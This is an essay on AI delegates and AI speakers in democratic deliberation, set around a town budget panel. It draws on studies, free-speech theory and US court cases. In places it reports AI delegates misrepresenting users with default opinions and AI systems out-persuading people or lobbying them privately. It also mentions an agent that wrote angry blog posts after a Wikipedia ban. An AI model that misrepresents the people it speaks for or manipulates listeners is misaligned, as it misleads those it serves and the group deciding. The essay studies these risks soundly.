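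Jarrett and colleagues argue that a delegate doesn't have to match a person's words. Requiring that is too strict, because she could have made the same point in a different style. It is also too lenient, because small errors can grow as a discussion goes on. They compare outcomes instead, and measure the error of a set of delegates as

max L( E[Q(ω) | people speak], E[Q(ω) | delegates speak] ).

ω is the group's final decision, and Q(ω) lists how much each participant values it. E is the average over chance variation in the discussion, and L measures the gap between the two results. The maximum is the largest gap across a range of group procedures and ways of valuing the outcome. A perfect set of delegates scores zero regardless of the wording the delegates use.

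In the experiment, another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement. Replacing one participant or the whole group with trained delegates changed the estimated agreement little or not at all, while untrained delegates noticeably lowered it. This is encouraging, but Jarrett and colleagues accept that only the people being represented can ultimately judge whether a delegate represents them.

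More seriously, their mediator tended to disregard criticisms that were very different from the rest. If the river resident is the only member who objects to a draft and the mediator ignores her, her delegate could write anything without changing the outcome. The full definition guards against this by considering many procedures, but the experiment used only one. An outcome test with a single procedure is therefore least informative about the people that procedure already neglects.

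The remaining check is to ask the user. Habermolt lets her edit or withdraw anything her delegate has written, and then recalculates the result. It also sends her a weekly email about the contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent her. In Pitkin's terms this is real accountability, and more than most voters have over a politician between elections. This check only works if she reads the email, though, and people who use delegates because they are short of time may not.

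### What people made of their delegates

Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of setting a budget. In the first, the person joined a discussion with four AI systems that played other members of the public. In the second, a delegate took the person's place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending a delegate and 6.1 for the single system. People rated the first two about equally fair.

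The headline result, from a longer questionnaire, is that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation. On the simple 10-point scale, they closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or about half. The participant was the only human in the direct discussion, so it was not much like a town meeting. Participants split evenly when asked to compare delegates with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't tried.

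Most participants agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately, but one reported, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". People's judgements of accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part themselves. They seem to get something from taking part that a more accurate delegate wouldn't provide.

People in the room may also want someone else to speak for them. Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, built a shared proxy for people who hesitate to raise a point. Everyone wears a headset that shows a virtual character called Bob sitting at the table. A participant privately chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest, picks a topic, and confirms one of three points the system offers. Bob waits for a pause and makes the point without saying whose it is. The system then privately prompts the participant to say whether Bob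 got it right.

Sixteen students tried Bob and an anonymous text board. Eight said they had used Bob for something they didn't say aloud, and three said the same of the board. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.0625). Bob spoke 13 times, and four of those times the others took up the subject within 20 seconds.

Bob's authorisation is unusually specific, because each speech starts from a point that one person has confirmed. But the system then rewords the point, so that person hasn't approved the sentence the group hears. Hiding that person's identity can also mislead the group. One participant said aloud that a candidate looked ideal and then had Bob agree. The others knew that Bob spoke for one of them but not which one, so one person's opinion could easily have sounded like two.

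### Where delegates go wrong

The best-documented failure is that delegates make people sound alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each discussion were, with scores closer to 1 meaning more alike. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the specific topic, although there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is".

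Giving delegates more information about their users didn't seem to help. Delegates with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's, probably because the model fills gaps in the memory with what it would have written anyway. If the river resident's delegate has a memory that includes her job and family but not her views on floods, the panel may hear a sensible, average opinion about flood walls that isn't hers.

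Delegates may also represent some groups less accurately than others. This is harder to establish because studies tend to report averages. An accuracy of 82% among 90 people means about 16 wrong predictions for each policy, and the average would be the same if all 16 were about members of one minority. Lazar and Manuali (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, citing research suggesting that language models summarise common opinions fairly well but tend to miss rare ones. Delegates built on the same models could easily have the same weakness, which would most affect people with unusual views. A town that wanted to use delegates would have to check their accuracy for each group.

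Differences in wealth and skill could matter as well. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of discussions among delegates for simulated people and measured how close the group's budget came to the one each person wanted. If a person wants shares p₁ to p₄ for the four priorities and the group chooses g₁ to g₄, the similarity is

100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|.

If someone wants to spend 60% on the wall, 20% on roads and 20% on libraries, and their group chooses 40%, 40% and 20%, the similarity is 80. In 6,000 discussions that used only Google's Gemini models, the average similarity was about 75. It was about 69 when people's preferences were compared with budgets from groups where they had no delegate, so having a delegate added about 6 points.

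Every extra 10 words that users told their delegates to write added 0.36 points. By this estimate, a user who asked for 100 words instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the value of having a delegate. Telling the delegate to be uncooperative also helped. The choice of model made less difference within the Gemini family, where the strongest model beat the weakest by 1.3 points. In a separate experiment with models from five companies, delegates using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large had the least.

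Anthis and colleagues assigned the models at random, so their results don't show that richer people had better delegates. But someone who pays for a stronger model would presumably keep its advantage in every discussion, and someone who has learned which instructions work would gain without paying. Four in five participants in the human study were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

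If the town responded by giving everyone the same delegate with the same settings, it would worsen the remaining problem, which is that a developer's preferences can enter every delegate built on its model. Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI systems with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own biases as they debated. Human representatives have biases too, but these partly cancel out when they point in different directions. If every resident's delegate slightly favours road repairs, these biases don't cancel out, and no resident would notice much wrong with her own delegate.

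Letting people choose among developers may help less than hoped. Some Habermolt users connect delegates they run themselves, presumably on a wider range of models. These delegates' opinions were as alike as those of the other delegates, with a similarity of 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general converge in this way. If so, every delegate reflects a default shared across models more than one company's preferences, and that default would be harder to detect by comparing models.

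### Speaking for those who can't object

*Future of Nature*, a London exhibition by the conservation charity WWF, is the closest thing to a working AI voice for absent parties that Scheuermann and Aristidou describe in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. It used AI to show how different human choices might affect the UK's environment, with the system narrating on behalf of nature. Policymakers and activists could then discuss the results. Scheuermann and Aristidou suggest that a later version could join such discussions directly.

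Nobody on the budget panel has a strong personal reason to mention the floods of 2090, and a system that raised them at every meeting would at least stop the others from forgetting. But its builder can't check what it says on behalf of future residents by interviewing them or comparing its predictions with what they later said, because they don't exist yet. The article reports no test of whether an AI represents absent parties' interests accurately, and it isn't obvious what such a test would look like.

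Scheuermann and Aristidou propose involving experts and other stakeholders, who would check the system's output for bias and decide whether it gets a voice or a vote. This puts identifiable people in charge, which is better than leaving the matter to the developer. But the experts then become the representatives, with the AI as their instrument, so the town should be able to question and dismiss them.

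Anyone appointing AI delegates for absent parties would also have to decide which parties get one. In a decision about a flood wall, future residents probably want the wall, but herons may need the wet meadow it would drain, and people not yet born downstream may need the wall not to be built. Giving a delegate to only one of these groups would settle part of the argument before the meeting began. It seems safer to let an AI delegate state interests and the evidence for them, and to leave the vote to people who can be held accountable for it.

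The case for an AI voice is weaker for groups that can speak for themselves. Scheuermann and Aristidou originally used the term "AI Voice" for systems that made recommendations on behalf of neglected business stakeholders such as customers. But a company can ask its customers what they want, and it has an interest in how an artificial customer answers. Similarly, if residents of a town's poorer neighbourhoods don't come to meetings because of shift work or childcare, a synthetic spokesperson gives the town an excuse not to address those obstacles. This objection applies much less to a delegate that the residents have chosen and instructed themselves.

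### Do delegates widen participation?

The hopeful view is that AI participants speak for their users. *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* argues that AI agents that know their users' preferences could attend public deliberations for them, and that the law would then follow people's actual interests more closely. At present, the law follows what elected representatives think those interests are, with occasional elections as a correction. But the paper does not recommend that AI replace human participation entirely.

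Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They concede that politicians often represent their voters poorly, that a good AI delegate might be more faithful, and that the experiment is worth running. But their main objections apply even to delegates that work well.

One is about the losers of a vote. Democracy keeps the peace partly because the losers can see that the procedure was fair, and anyone can understand a majority vote. Lazar and Manuali doubt that people would accept defeat by a procedure that runs through a language model, since nobody can inspect how it reached its result. This is convincing against a system that writes the group's decision itself, but less so against delegates that only vote, because the count can remain as simple as before. Habermolt's voting rule is public, for example, and anyone with the rankings could repeat the calculation.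 But the losers can't inspect why each delegate ranked the statements as it did, so they would need some assurance that the winners' delegates had voted as the winners wanted.

Another objection is that taking part in politics is valuable in itself, and people don't become better citizens by sending an AI delegate. The experiment with 746 people gives this some support, since participants preferred to take part themselves even when they thought their delegate had been accurate. But many people don't take part now, and they lose no civic practice by sending a delegate to a meeting they would have skipped. The objection is strongest when people who would otherwise have come send a delegate instead, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

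Lazar and Manuali also worry that a delegate will keep repeating what a person said in her interview, when she might have changed her mind by arguing with her neighbours. They accept that repeated interviews could keep the delegate up to date, but think that meeting people who disagree has a value that updates cannot replace. The evidence on this is mixed. In the same experiment, people's own preferred budgets moved almost as much when a delegate took part for them (an average of 13.9 percentage points) as when they took part directly (15.4). However, some of the movement may have come from thinking about the topic, and neither version involved meeting a human opponent.

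Finally, they doubt whether a group of delegates would think as well as a group of people. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, and political argument brings out facts that would otherwise stay hidden. The similarity scores from Habermolt seem to justify this doubt, at least for delegates that work from memory.

Lazar and Manuali see a better use for language models in the informal public sphere, the unofficial conversation in which citizens learn about issues and criticise their leaders. Models could moderate online discussions, reorder social media feeds to reduce polarisation, translate documents and explain them in simpler words. They don't think the models available at the time could be trusted with these jobs, but they expect that developers could train and test models for them. Similarly, in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez,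 Pei and Pentland (2026) prefer using AI to make it easier for people to deliberate over schemes in which people hand over their votes.

On this view, the river resident could use AI to understand the budget and prepare her argument, but she would have to make the argument and vote herself. That is good advice if she can attend. But she works nights, so without a delegate she may go unrepresented, and one that reports what she said in an interview about the flood wall seems better than nothing. Before offering her a delegate, the town should check whether it could hold the meeting at another time.

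## Freedom of speech for AI speakers and their listeners

If the chair of the budget panel switches off the AI delegate that speaks for the river resident because he dislikes her views, he has silenced her. It's less clear whether he violates anyone's freedom of speech if he stops an AI member that represents nobody from arguing that the mayor's favourite road project is a waste of money. That depends on what freedom of speech is for and who has it.

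### Isegoria and parrhesia

The ancient Athenians had two words that translators usually render as "freedom of speech". In *Free Expression or Equal Speech?* (2021), the political theorist Teresa Bejan connects *isegoria* with a right to address others and have them listen to and consider what one says. Athenian citizens exercised it in their democratic assembly. In *Two Concepts of Freedom (of Speech)* (2019), she defines *parrhesia* as the licence to say what one pleased, how and when one pleased.

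In ancient Athens, people could speak freely without having the right to address the assembly. Foreigners and slaves had no such right, but the orator Demosthenes remarked that they spoke more freely there than citizens did in some other cities.

Isegoria would give an AI more than parrhesia would. The panel's AI would have a right to speak, and the residents would owe it a hearing. Bejan argues that this equality is relational, meaning that it concerns how members regard each other rather than how much of something each gets. Equal speakers treat each other's voices as "on a par". So isegoria wouldn't necessarily entitle the AI to 12 minutes, but it would require the residents to treat the AI as a peer, and no present system clearly has the standing to demand that.

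Parrhesia would let the AI criticise the road project bluntly without obliging anyone to listen. That seems easier to grant, since a town gets little from an adviser that praises every plan. But the developer, as well as the chair, can restrict the AI's frankness. If the developer has trained the model to avoid controversial subjects, the AI might get a full turn to speak and still say nothing of interest.

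In his lectures on parrhesia, or frank speech, Michel Foucault says that the speaker must take a risk, so a tyrant can't practise parrhesia because he has nothing to fear. By that standard, an AI that doesn't mind being switched off can't practise it either. Its criticism may still be correct, but listeners can't take personal risk as a sign that it means what it says, as they can when a town employee risks her job by criticising the mayor's project.

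The distinction also helps to describe what a resident might lose. Suppose the river resident can say whatever she likes, but after each remark the others ask the AI whether she is right. Nobody has interfered with her free expression, but she lacks equal speech because the others no longer treat her voice as equal to the AI's.

### Who would be speaking?

Philosophers and judges have defended free speech by appealing to the speaker's autonomy, listeners' access to ideas, self-government, and distrust of government power. The autonomy argument is the hardest to extend to AI because it applies only to speakers who can be wronged. On this argument, stopping someone from expressing her thoughts wrongs her even if nobody would have listened.

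The philosopher Étienne Brown, in the Blog of the APA's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), reports two arguments that chatbots don't qualify. Christian List holds that AI agents can't reasonably have moral rights of their own because they lack consciousness. John Basl and Joseph Bowen suggest an argument that runs as follows:

1. Only a conscious being can have well-being, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.
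2. Only a being with well-being can hold moral rights.
3. So a chatbot that isn't conscious has no moral right to free speech.

This argument faces the same uncertainty about consciousness and interests as an AI's claim to a vote. Even a conscious AI would have a right to free speech only if it had an interest in expressing its views, and a system that doesn't care whether it speaks may have no such interest.

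List's argument leaves open that AI output might be protected as somebody else's speech. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that it isn't protected, because nobody with rights is communicating. The AI has no constitutional rights. The developer isn't speaking either, because it has built a system that can produce almost any statement, including many that the developer never thought of or would reject. The output doesn't express the developer's thoughts, just as a child's speech doesn't express her parents' thoughts. If a user asks a question, the answer is no more her speech than if she had asked another person. Salib accepts that restrictions on AI can make it harder for people to speak or to hear others, and he thinks courts should review such restrictions, though less strictly than they review laws against speech itself.

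Two American advocacy groups disagree about whose expression a chatbot's output carries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that the output often reflects the user's instructions and so carries human expression. *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, argues that developers make expressive choices when they select training data, fine-tune a model and filter its answers. Both points seem right about some outputs. A resident who has a chatbot shorten her speech is still giving her own speech. But a developer that has shaped how its model writes about budgets in general hasn't necessarily taken a position on a particular town's flood wall.

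An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, proposes sorting these cases with a test borrowed from US copyright law, based on how much a human contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. Under this test, a journalist who uses AI to tighten her prose counts as the speaker. An artist who picks and arranges unpredictable AI images counts as the speaker only for the selection and arrangement. A campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to win votes and lets them decide what to say doesn't count as the speaker.

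On this test, a delegate that repeats what the river resident said in her interview is probably expressing her speech. If it fills a gap in its memory with the model's default opinion, that part isn't hers. The panel's AI member fails the test if the town told it only to find the best budget, because no human chose what it would argue. To make the test easier to use, the essay would presume in favour of people who can show their contribution, for instance with drafts or chat logs, and against output that appears faster than any human could oversee.

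### What listeners would lose

The case for protecting AI output is much stronger if it rests on the interests of people who want to hear it. Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US Constitution, may cover speech by "strong AI", their term for hypothetical machines that can think. They note that courts and scholars increasingly justify free speech by its value to listeners and by the need to limit government power, and that neither reason requires a human speaker. They admit that protecting AI speech may have odd or even dangerous results, and suggest that the law could keep its focus on humans by looking more closely at how expression benefits and harms its listeners.

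Many legal systems recognise listeners' interests. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it. On this view, the residents who wanted to hear the rest of the AI's argument have a complaint against the chair, even if the AI has none.

The Knight essay objects that the American cases on a right to listen involved someone keeping a human speaker's message from an audience. People may enjoy whale songs without having a constitutional right to hear them, and at least one court has rejected a claimed right to hear captive monkeys. The essay adds that AI outputs recombine things humans have already expressed, and that listeners can generally get those things in other ways.

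The objection about precedent is serious for American lawyers. The comparison with whales is less convincing, because whale song contains nothing that would help anyone choose between a road and a flood wall. It is also unclear whether listeners can get the same information elsewhere. If the AI compares forty years of accounts and finds that the town has paid twice for the same repair, it gives residents information that they could in theory have found themselves but would not have.

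Brown raises the different problem that a right to information can support regulation as well as oppose it. He imagines a law that bans chatbots from the market unless their developers can show that the chatbots are politically unbiased and reflect a range of views. If the right to information is a right against state interference, this law violates it by keeping users from chatbots they want. But the philosopher Rubén Marciel argues that citizens also have an interest in their fellow citizens being well informed, since badly informed voters may support harmful policies. Brown notes that if the right also protects this interest, it might require the government to intervene, perhaps with the same law.

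The budget panel, for example, could require its AI member to give the best case for each of the three projects without recommending any. That rule would wrong a resident, who is entitled to argue for what she believes, but applying it to the AI might best serve the listeners. Listeners' rights therefore protect an AI's speech less securely than a speaker's right would, because they allow any limit that leaves the listeners better off.

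### Self-government and distrust of officials

Free speech also matters for self-government, because citizens can't decide well about a wall if someone keeps the arguments about it from them. This reason for protecting speech applies to an analysis of the town budget even if an AI wrote it, but less clearly to a chatbot playing a character from a fantasy novel. It could also justify limiting AI speech if so much of it reached the meeting that residents could no longer work out what they thought.

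Of the arguments for free speech, distrust of government requires the fewest assumptions about the AI. Officials are poor judges of which opinions to suppress, because they gain from suppressing criticism of themselves. A council that removed an AI system for finding waste in its budget would be abusing its power whether or not the system had a mind. FIRE relies on this argument when it warns that, if chatbot output weren't speech, officials could control what people learn from it according to their own ideology. Brown's imagined law on political bias illustrates the danger, since someone in government would have to decide which chatbots are biased.

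But on the budget panel, the town probably chose the AI and wrote its instructions. Residents then have reason to distrust what the AI says, as well as attempts to silence it, because the mayor's office could have told it to favour the roads. Editing those instructions may not look like censorship, since American law generally lets a government decide what its own messages say. It would help to publish the instructions and to have someone independent of the council write them.

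The argument for free speech based on distrust of government also doesn't address private power. A developer can remove a view from millions of conversations by changing how it trains a model, and the First Amendment doesn't prevent this because it limits only governments.

### Companies as speakers

American law already protects speakers that aren't human, namely companies. Whether this helps AI depends on why companies have the protection.

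In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court relied on the value of corporate speech to listeners and to public discussion. By that reasoning, the speaker's identity matters little, and AI output seems to have an equally good claim to protection. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms moderate posts, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that companies have First Amendment rights because they are composed of human beings who have them. The Knight essay builds on this reason, arguing that a company can express what its shareholders, directors and officers want to say, while a swarm of autonomous AI agents may not be expressing anything on anyone's behalf. It adds that courts can hold a company legally accountable, but not a machine.

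Companies also use AI to speak, which makes it harder to tell whether a human chose what is expressed. Barrett considered a platform whose owners use AI to remove posts supporting a particular candidate, where the software carries out a human choice. She contrasted this with owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful content" and let it decide what is hateful, and she asked whether any human had made an expressive choice in that case.

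If a paving company sends an AI to the budget panel with a script in favour of road repairs, Barrett's approach would seem to treat the script as the company's own speech, with a good claim to protection. The claim would be weaker if the company told the AI only to study the budget and give an honest opinion, because no human would have chosen the message. Residents would probably learn more from the honest opinion, so giving it less protection seems backwards from their point of view. The two justifications for corporate speech therefore lead to different conclusions about the most useful kind of AI participant, and the Supreme Court has not had to choose between them for AI.

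### American law after *Garcia*

The best-known American ruling on whether chatbot output is speech came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court focused on the users' right to receive the output, not on any right of the company to publish it.

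In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted part of this defence. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports that she let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Her reason, quoted in Legal Newsline, was that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. She let most of the claims go ahead.

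Conway was ruling on an early motion and left open whether chatbot output is speech, as the law journal article *The Listener's First Amendment* points out. The article contrasts her approach with *Walters*, a defamation case in which the court applied the ordinary rules to chatbot output as though it were a publisher's speech.

With FIRE's support, Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, but EFF reports that the judge denied the request. The parties then settled and the court dismissed the case, according to *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (Mealey's, 2026), so no appeals court has reviewed Conway's ruling.

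The later cases haven't settled the matter either. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn photos of real people into fake nude images, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law restricts free speech. In September 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law because he thought xAI had waited too long to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. On October 2, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, MPR News reports in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). That order is temporary and isn't a ruling that AI images are protected speech.

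In another case, victims' families and survivors allege that ChatGPT played a role in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One widow told the court in October 2026 that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a shield. In late November, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims.

These lawsuits are mostly about whether a company must pay for harm, but their outcome could affect what AI participants can say. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, FIRE describes two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. They sued the publisher and lost because the appeals court thought such liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. FIRE expects developers who face broad liability to stop their models from discussing whole subjects. A town's AI member might then refuse to estimate flood risk. Still, a rule made for books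 may not suit chatbots, because a mushroom guide gives every reader the same text, while a chatbot can respond for months to one troubled teenager.

Even a clear ruling that AI output is speech would not give an AI a place on a budget panel. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require officials to listen to members of the public when they make policy. So even for humans, American free-speech law protects something closer to parrhesia (the freedom to speak frankly) than to isegoria (the equal right to address the assembly).

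### Meiklejohn's town meeting

The chair of a meeting regularly has to limit speech, and most of these limits silence nobody's view. The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn explained why in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), using the traditional New England town meeting, where residents gather to decide the town's business. Nobody may speak until the moderator calls on them, and the moderator can stop anyone who wanders from the question or becomes abusive. Meiklejohn thought these rules did not violate free speech because what matters is "not that everyone shall speak, but that everything worth saying shall be said".

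One of his examples fits AI surprisingly well. If twenty like-minded citizens agree on an argument and one of them reads it out, the other nineteen have no claim to read it again. A moderator who stops them reduces their share of the speaking time but doesn't keep any idea from the voters.

Meiklejohn's moderator may not refuse to hear a view because he thinks it false, unwise or dangerous. The citizens have to judge that for themselves, and they can't judge an argument they haven't heard. Meiklejohn applied this even to people who would destroy free institutions if they could. We listen to them, he wrote, "not because they desire to speak, but because we need to hear". This argument is easy to apply to AI because it doesn't depend on whether the system desires to speak.

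### Capping an AI's speaking time

Meiklejohn's principle seems to permit a cap on the AI's time. Suppose the panel gives each resident 14 minutes and the AI four. If the AI can make all its relevant points in four minutes, or if the residents make some of them first, everything worth saying still gets said. On this principle, the AI's smaller share isn't a reason to object.

The cap becomes a problem if it keeps out relevant information. Suppose the AI has found that the wall would stand on an old landfill, that the road contractor's price leaves out drainage, and that the library roof won't last the winter. If each point takes two minutes to explain, the panel will hear only two of them. The town could solve this and keep the cap, for example by having the AI list its points in writing before the meeting and letting any resident ask for more detail.

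A cap can also suppress a view while appearing to treat all views alike. If the AI is the only member in favour of longer library hours, limiting it to four minutes also limits the case for the library to four minutes, while the case for the roads may get half an hour. The chair may not have intended this, but the voters will have heard much less of one side. Christiano's proposal to divide the time among the options would prevent this imbalance, because a resident or the AI could use the library's 20 minutes.

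A harder problem is that an AI might produce 200 relevant and accurate points about the budget, whereas Meiklejohn could assume that the things worth saying would more or less fit into an evening. The panel can't hear all 200 in an hour, and whoever chooses among them gains a good deal of power over the result. The AI would partly set the agenda if it chose, while the chair could leave out points he dislikes and say that he ran out of time. It may be best to let the residents choose from the full list, although they would have to read all 200 points to do so.

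### Excluding an AI that has something to say

Meiklejohn's principle that everything worth saying should be said also counts against excluding an AI when only it has a relevant point to make. If only the AI has noticed the landfill and the town bars it from the meeting, the residents will vote on the wall without knowing there is landfill beneath it.

But the principle requires only that someone make the point. A clerk could read out the AI's finding, or a resident could check it and present it as her own. So the principle doesn't entitle the AI to a seat, a turn to speak or a vote. Once someone has made the point, the AI has no further claim under the principle to be at the meeting, unless the residents have questions that only it can answer, such as how it identified the landfill. They would then need it available, much as they might need an engineer.

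A rule against all AI speakers could be defended as fair because it doesn't single out any opinion, and the town may already limit the floor to residents for a similar reason. The rule satisfies Meiklejohn's ban on excluding views because the moderator disagrees with them. But it can still fail his larger aim, since the landfill goes unmentioned whatever the reason for the AI's absence. The town also can't make an exception only for AIs that have something new to contribute, because it won't know which those are until it has looked at what they produce. An easy way to find out would be to accept written submissions from any AI and require a resident's signature before one reaches the floor.

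Bejan's account of equal speech fits this arrangement. She connects equal speech more closely with freedom of association than with freedom of thought, and observes that places where people speak as equals still depend on excluding some people, which she regards as a potential problem. Perhaps the residents may exclude the AI from their circle of peers so that they can keep treating each other as equals, but that wouldn't entitle them to ignore what it has found.

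Limits on AI speech are easier to justify in a meeting than in public debate. The legal scholar Robert Post argued in *Meiklejohn's Mistake* (1993) that a town meeting has an agenda and a moderator, while in a democracy people must be able to argue about the agenda itself. No one has the right to moderate a whole country's debate. A four-minute cap on the panel's AI is an ordinary rule of order, but officials would have to enforce a national limit on how much AI-written political argument people may publish. Human speakers are protected from officials because of distrust of their power over speech, and that distrust would apply to limits on AI-written argument too.

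Public debate also lets a speaker who is excluded from one place speak in another. The Knight essay cites a March 2026 story from the news site 404 Media about an AI agent that wrote angry blog posts after it was banned from creating Wikipedia articles. The ban applied only to Wikipedia, so anyone interested could still read the agent's side of the dispute. The landfill warning is different, because a blog post that the residents find a week after the vote comes too late to help them.

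## Equal speaking time

A rule of equal speaking time gives every participant the same number of minutes, turns or words. The rule is ancient, easy to check and hard to accuse of bias. But until recently it applied only to humans, who can't write a page in under a second as some AI systems can.

### From the water clock to the chairman's formula

The courts of ancient Athens timed speeches with water. In *An Athenian Clepsydra*, Suzanne Young describes one of their clocks, a clay pot from about 400 BC with a spout near the bottom. A hole just below the rim let officials fill it to the same level each time. The pot holds 6.4 litres, which run out in six minutes. Before each day's trials, the Athenians chose an official by lot to watch the water so that nobody could tamper with it. They stopped the flow while a clerk read out laws.

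Athenian courts timed speeches with a water clock and gave both sides of a lawsuit the same amount of time, with more for larger cases. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, the first speech got ten measures of water if more than 5,000 drachmas were at stake, and five if the sum was below 1,000. At the rate of the surviving clock, that is about 30 and 15 minutes.

Equal time suits a trial, where two opponents address the same jury about the same question. Even there, the water clock equalised only the time, and a litigant with money could hire a professional such as Lysias to write his speech. Plato doubted that anyone could teach the judges the truth in the short time the clock allowed.

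For a larger meeting, *The Chairman's Problem* (1961) gives the rule as a formula. If the meeting lasts m minutes and has n participants, the chairman gives each of them m/n minutes. In a three-hour meeting of 12 people, each gets 15 minutes, and in a 60-minute meeting of the budget panel's five members, each gets 12. The idea is that people with equal votes should have equal opportunities to influence the voting beforehand, as far as that depends on the chairman.

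In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) calculates how long a meeting would last if everyone spoke for ten minutes. A committee of ten would need an hour and 40 minutes, while ten thousand citizens would need more than 200 eight-hour days. Equal time for everyone is therefore possible only in small groups.

Dahl adds that in real town meetings a few people do most of the talking. The others may have stage fright, feel that they know too little, or find that someone has already made their point. Only the last reason is likely to keep an AI quiet. If two residents each use four of their 12 minutes and everyone else uses all 12, the AI's share of the talking rises from 20% to 27% without anyone breaking the rule.

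### Speaking time among humans

People who talk more tend to gain authority. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren et al., 2020) found that the longer someone spoke in a small group, the more likely the other members were to see them as a leader, even after allowing for intelligence, personality and gender.

How long people speak also depends on more than how much they have to say. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) compared small groups with different numbers of women, some deciding by majority and others unanimously. Overall, women had less voice and authority than men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women when the majority decided. Everyone had the same formal right to speak, so an open floor can leave some members with less than their share. That is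 a good reason for the panel to time its human members, whatever it does about the AI.

The usual measure of how evenly a group shares the talking is the Gini coefficient. *Talk Democracy Over Time*, for example, uses one to chart participation in 1,388 town meetings between 1970 and 1998. If xᵢ is the amount that member i speaks, n is the number of members and x̄ is the average, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

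G is 0 when everyone speaks for the same amount of time and approaches 1 when one member of a large group does all the talking. If the panel's AI spoke for 40 minutes and each of the four residents for five, G would be 280/600, or about 0.47.

Feedback between meetings can also even out a discussion, without a chair timing the speakers. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, built an AI mediator called Emily that collects private feedback after a meeting. Before the next one, Emily passes the feedback on anonymously, asks each person to set a goal, such as leaving more room for others, and then asks about a time when they failed to meet it. Psychologists call this the induced hypocrisy procedure. People tend to change their behaviour when they notice that it falls short of their values.

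Houtti and colleagues tested Emily on 28 people in seven groups, each of which met both with and without it. With Emily, speaking times were more balanced and the meetings were better, but seven groups is a small sample. When ten people at a consulting firm tried the system in their ordinary meetings, they used it to reflect on their own behaviour rather than to exchange feedback, partly because they couldn't judge how credible the anonymous feedback was.

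These studies give some support for sharing out speaking time. They don't establish that members with equal time have equal influence, even in all-human groups.

### What 12 minutes leave unequal

In a spoken meeting, people talk at roughly 150 words a minute, so 12 minutes is about 1,800 words. An AI voice can't go much faster if residents are to follow it. The same rule would work differently in a written discussion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), competitive debaters recruited for online chats took 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, or about 400 words in 12 minutes. The AI systems in the same chats wrote 294 words in less than a second. If the budget panel met by text and its clock ran only while a member was writing, the AI could fill the residents' screens and have nearly all its time left.

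The panel could instead count the minutes the others spend reading. This would be fairer, because the members are competing for attention, but the chair would have to estimate how fast everyone reads.

Preparation is also unequal. The river resident works nights and may have only one evening to read the budget, whereas the AI can go through all of the town's accounts shortly before the meeting. A longer preparation period would help her, but it wouldn't make their preparation equal.

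Knowing the listener can also give a speaker an advantage. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, mention experiments in which language models tailored their messages to a listener's psychological profile or personal data. In a small town, the residents could have this advantage. A neighbour may know that the man who opposes the wall lost money on the last one, which probably isn't in any file the AI has read. If the town gives the AI the residents' emails and old survey answers, the AI could have the advantage instead.

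A speech to the whole panel has to suit four different people, but a private conversation can answer each person's doubts. Dahl points out that much discussion of public matters takes place outside the assembly. On the evening before the meeting, the AI could hold separate 15-minute conversations with all four residents at once. A resident would need 45 minutes to lobby the other three in the same way. None of these conversations would count towards anyone's 12 minutes of speaking time.

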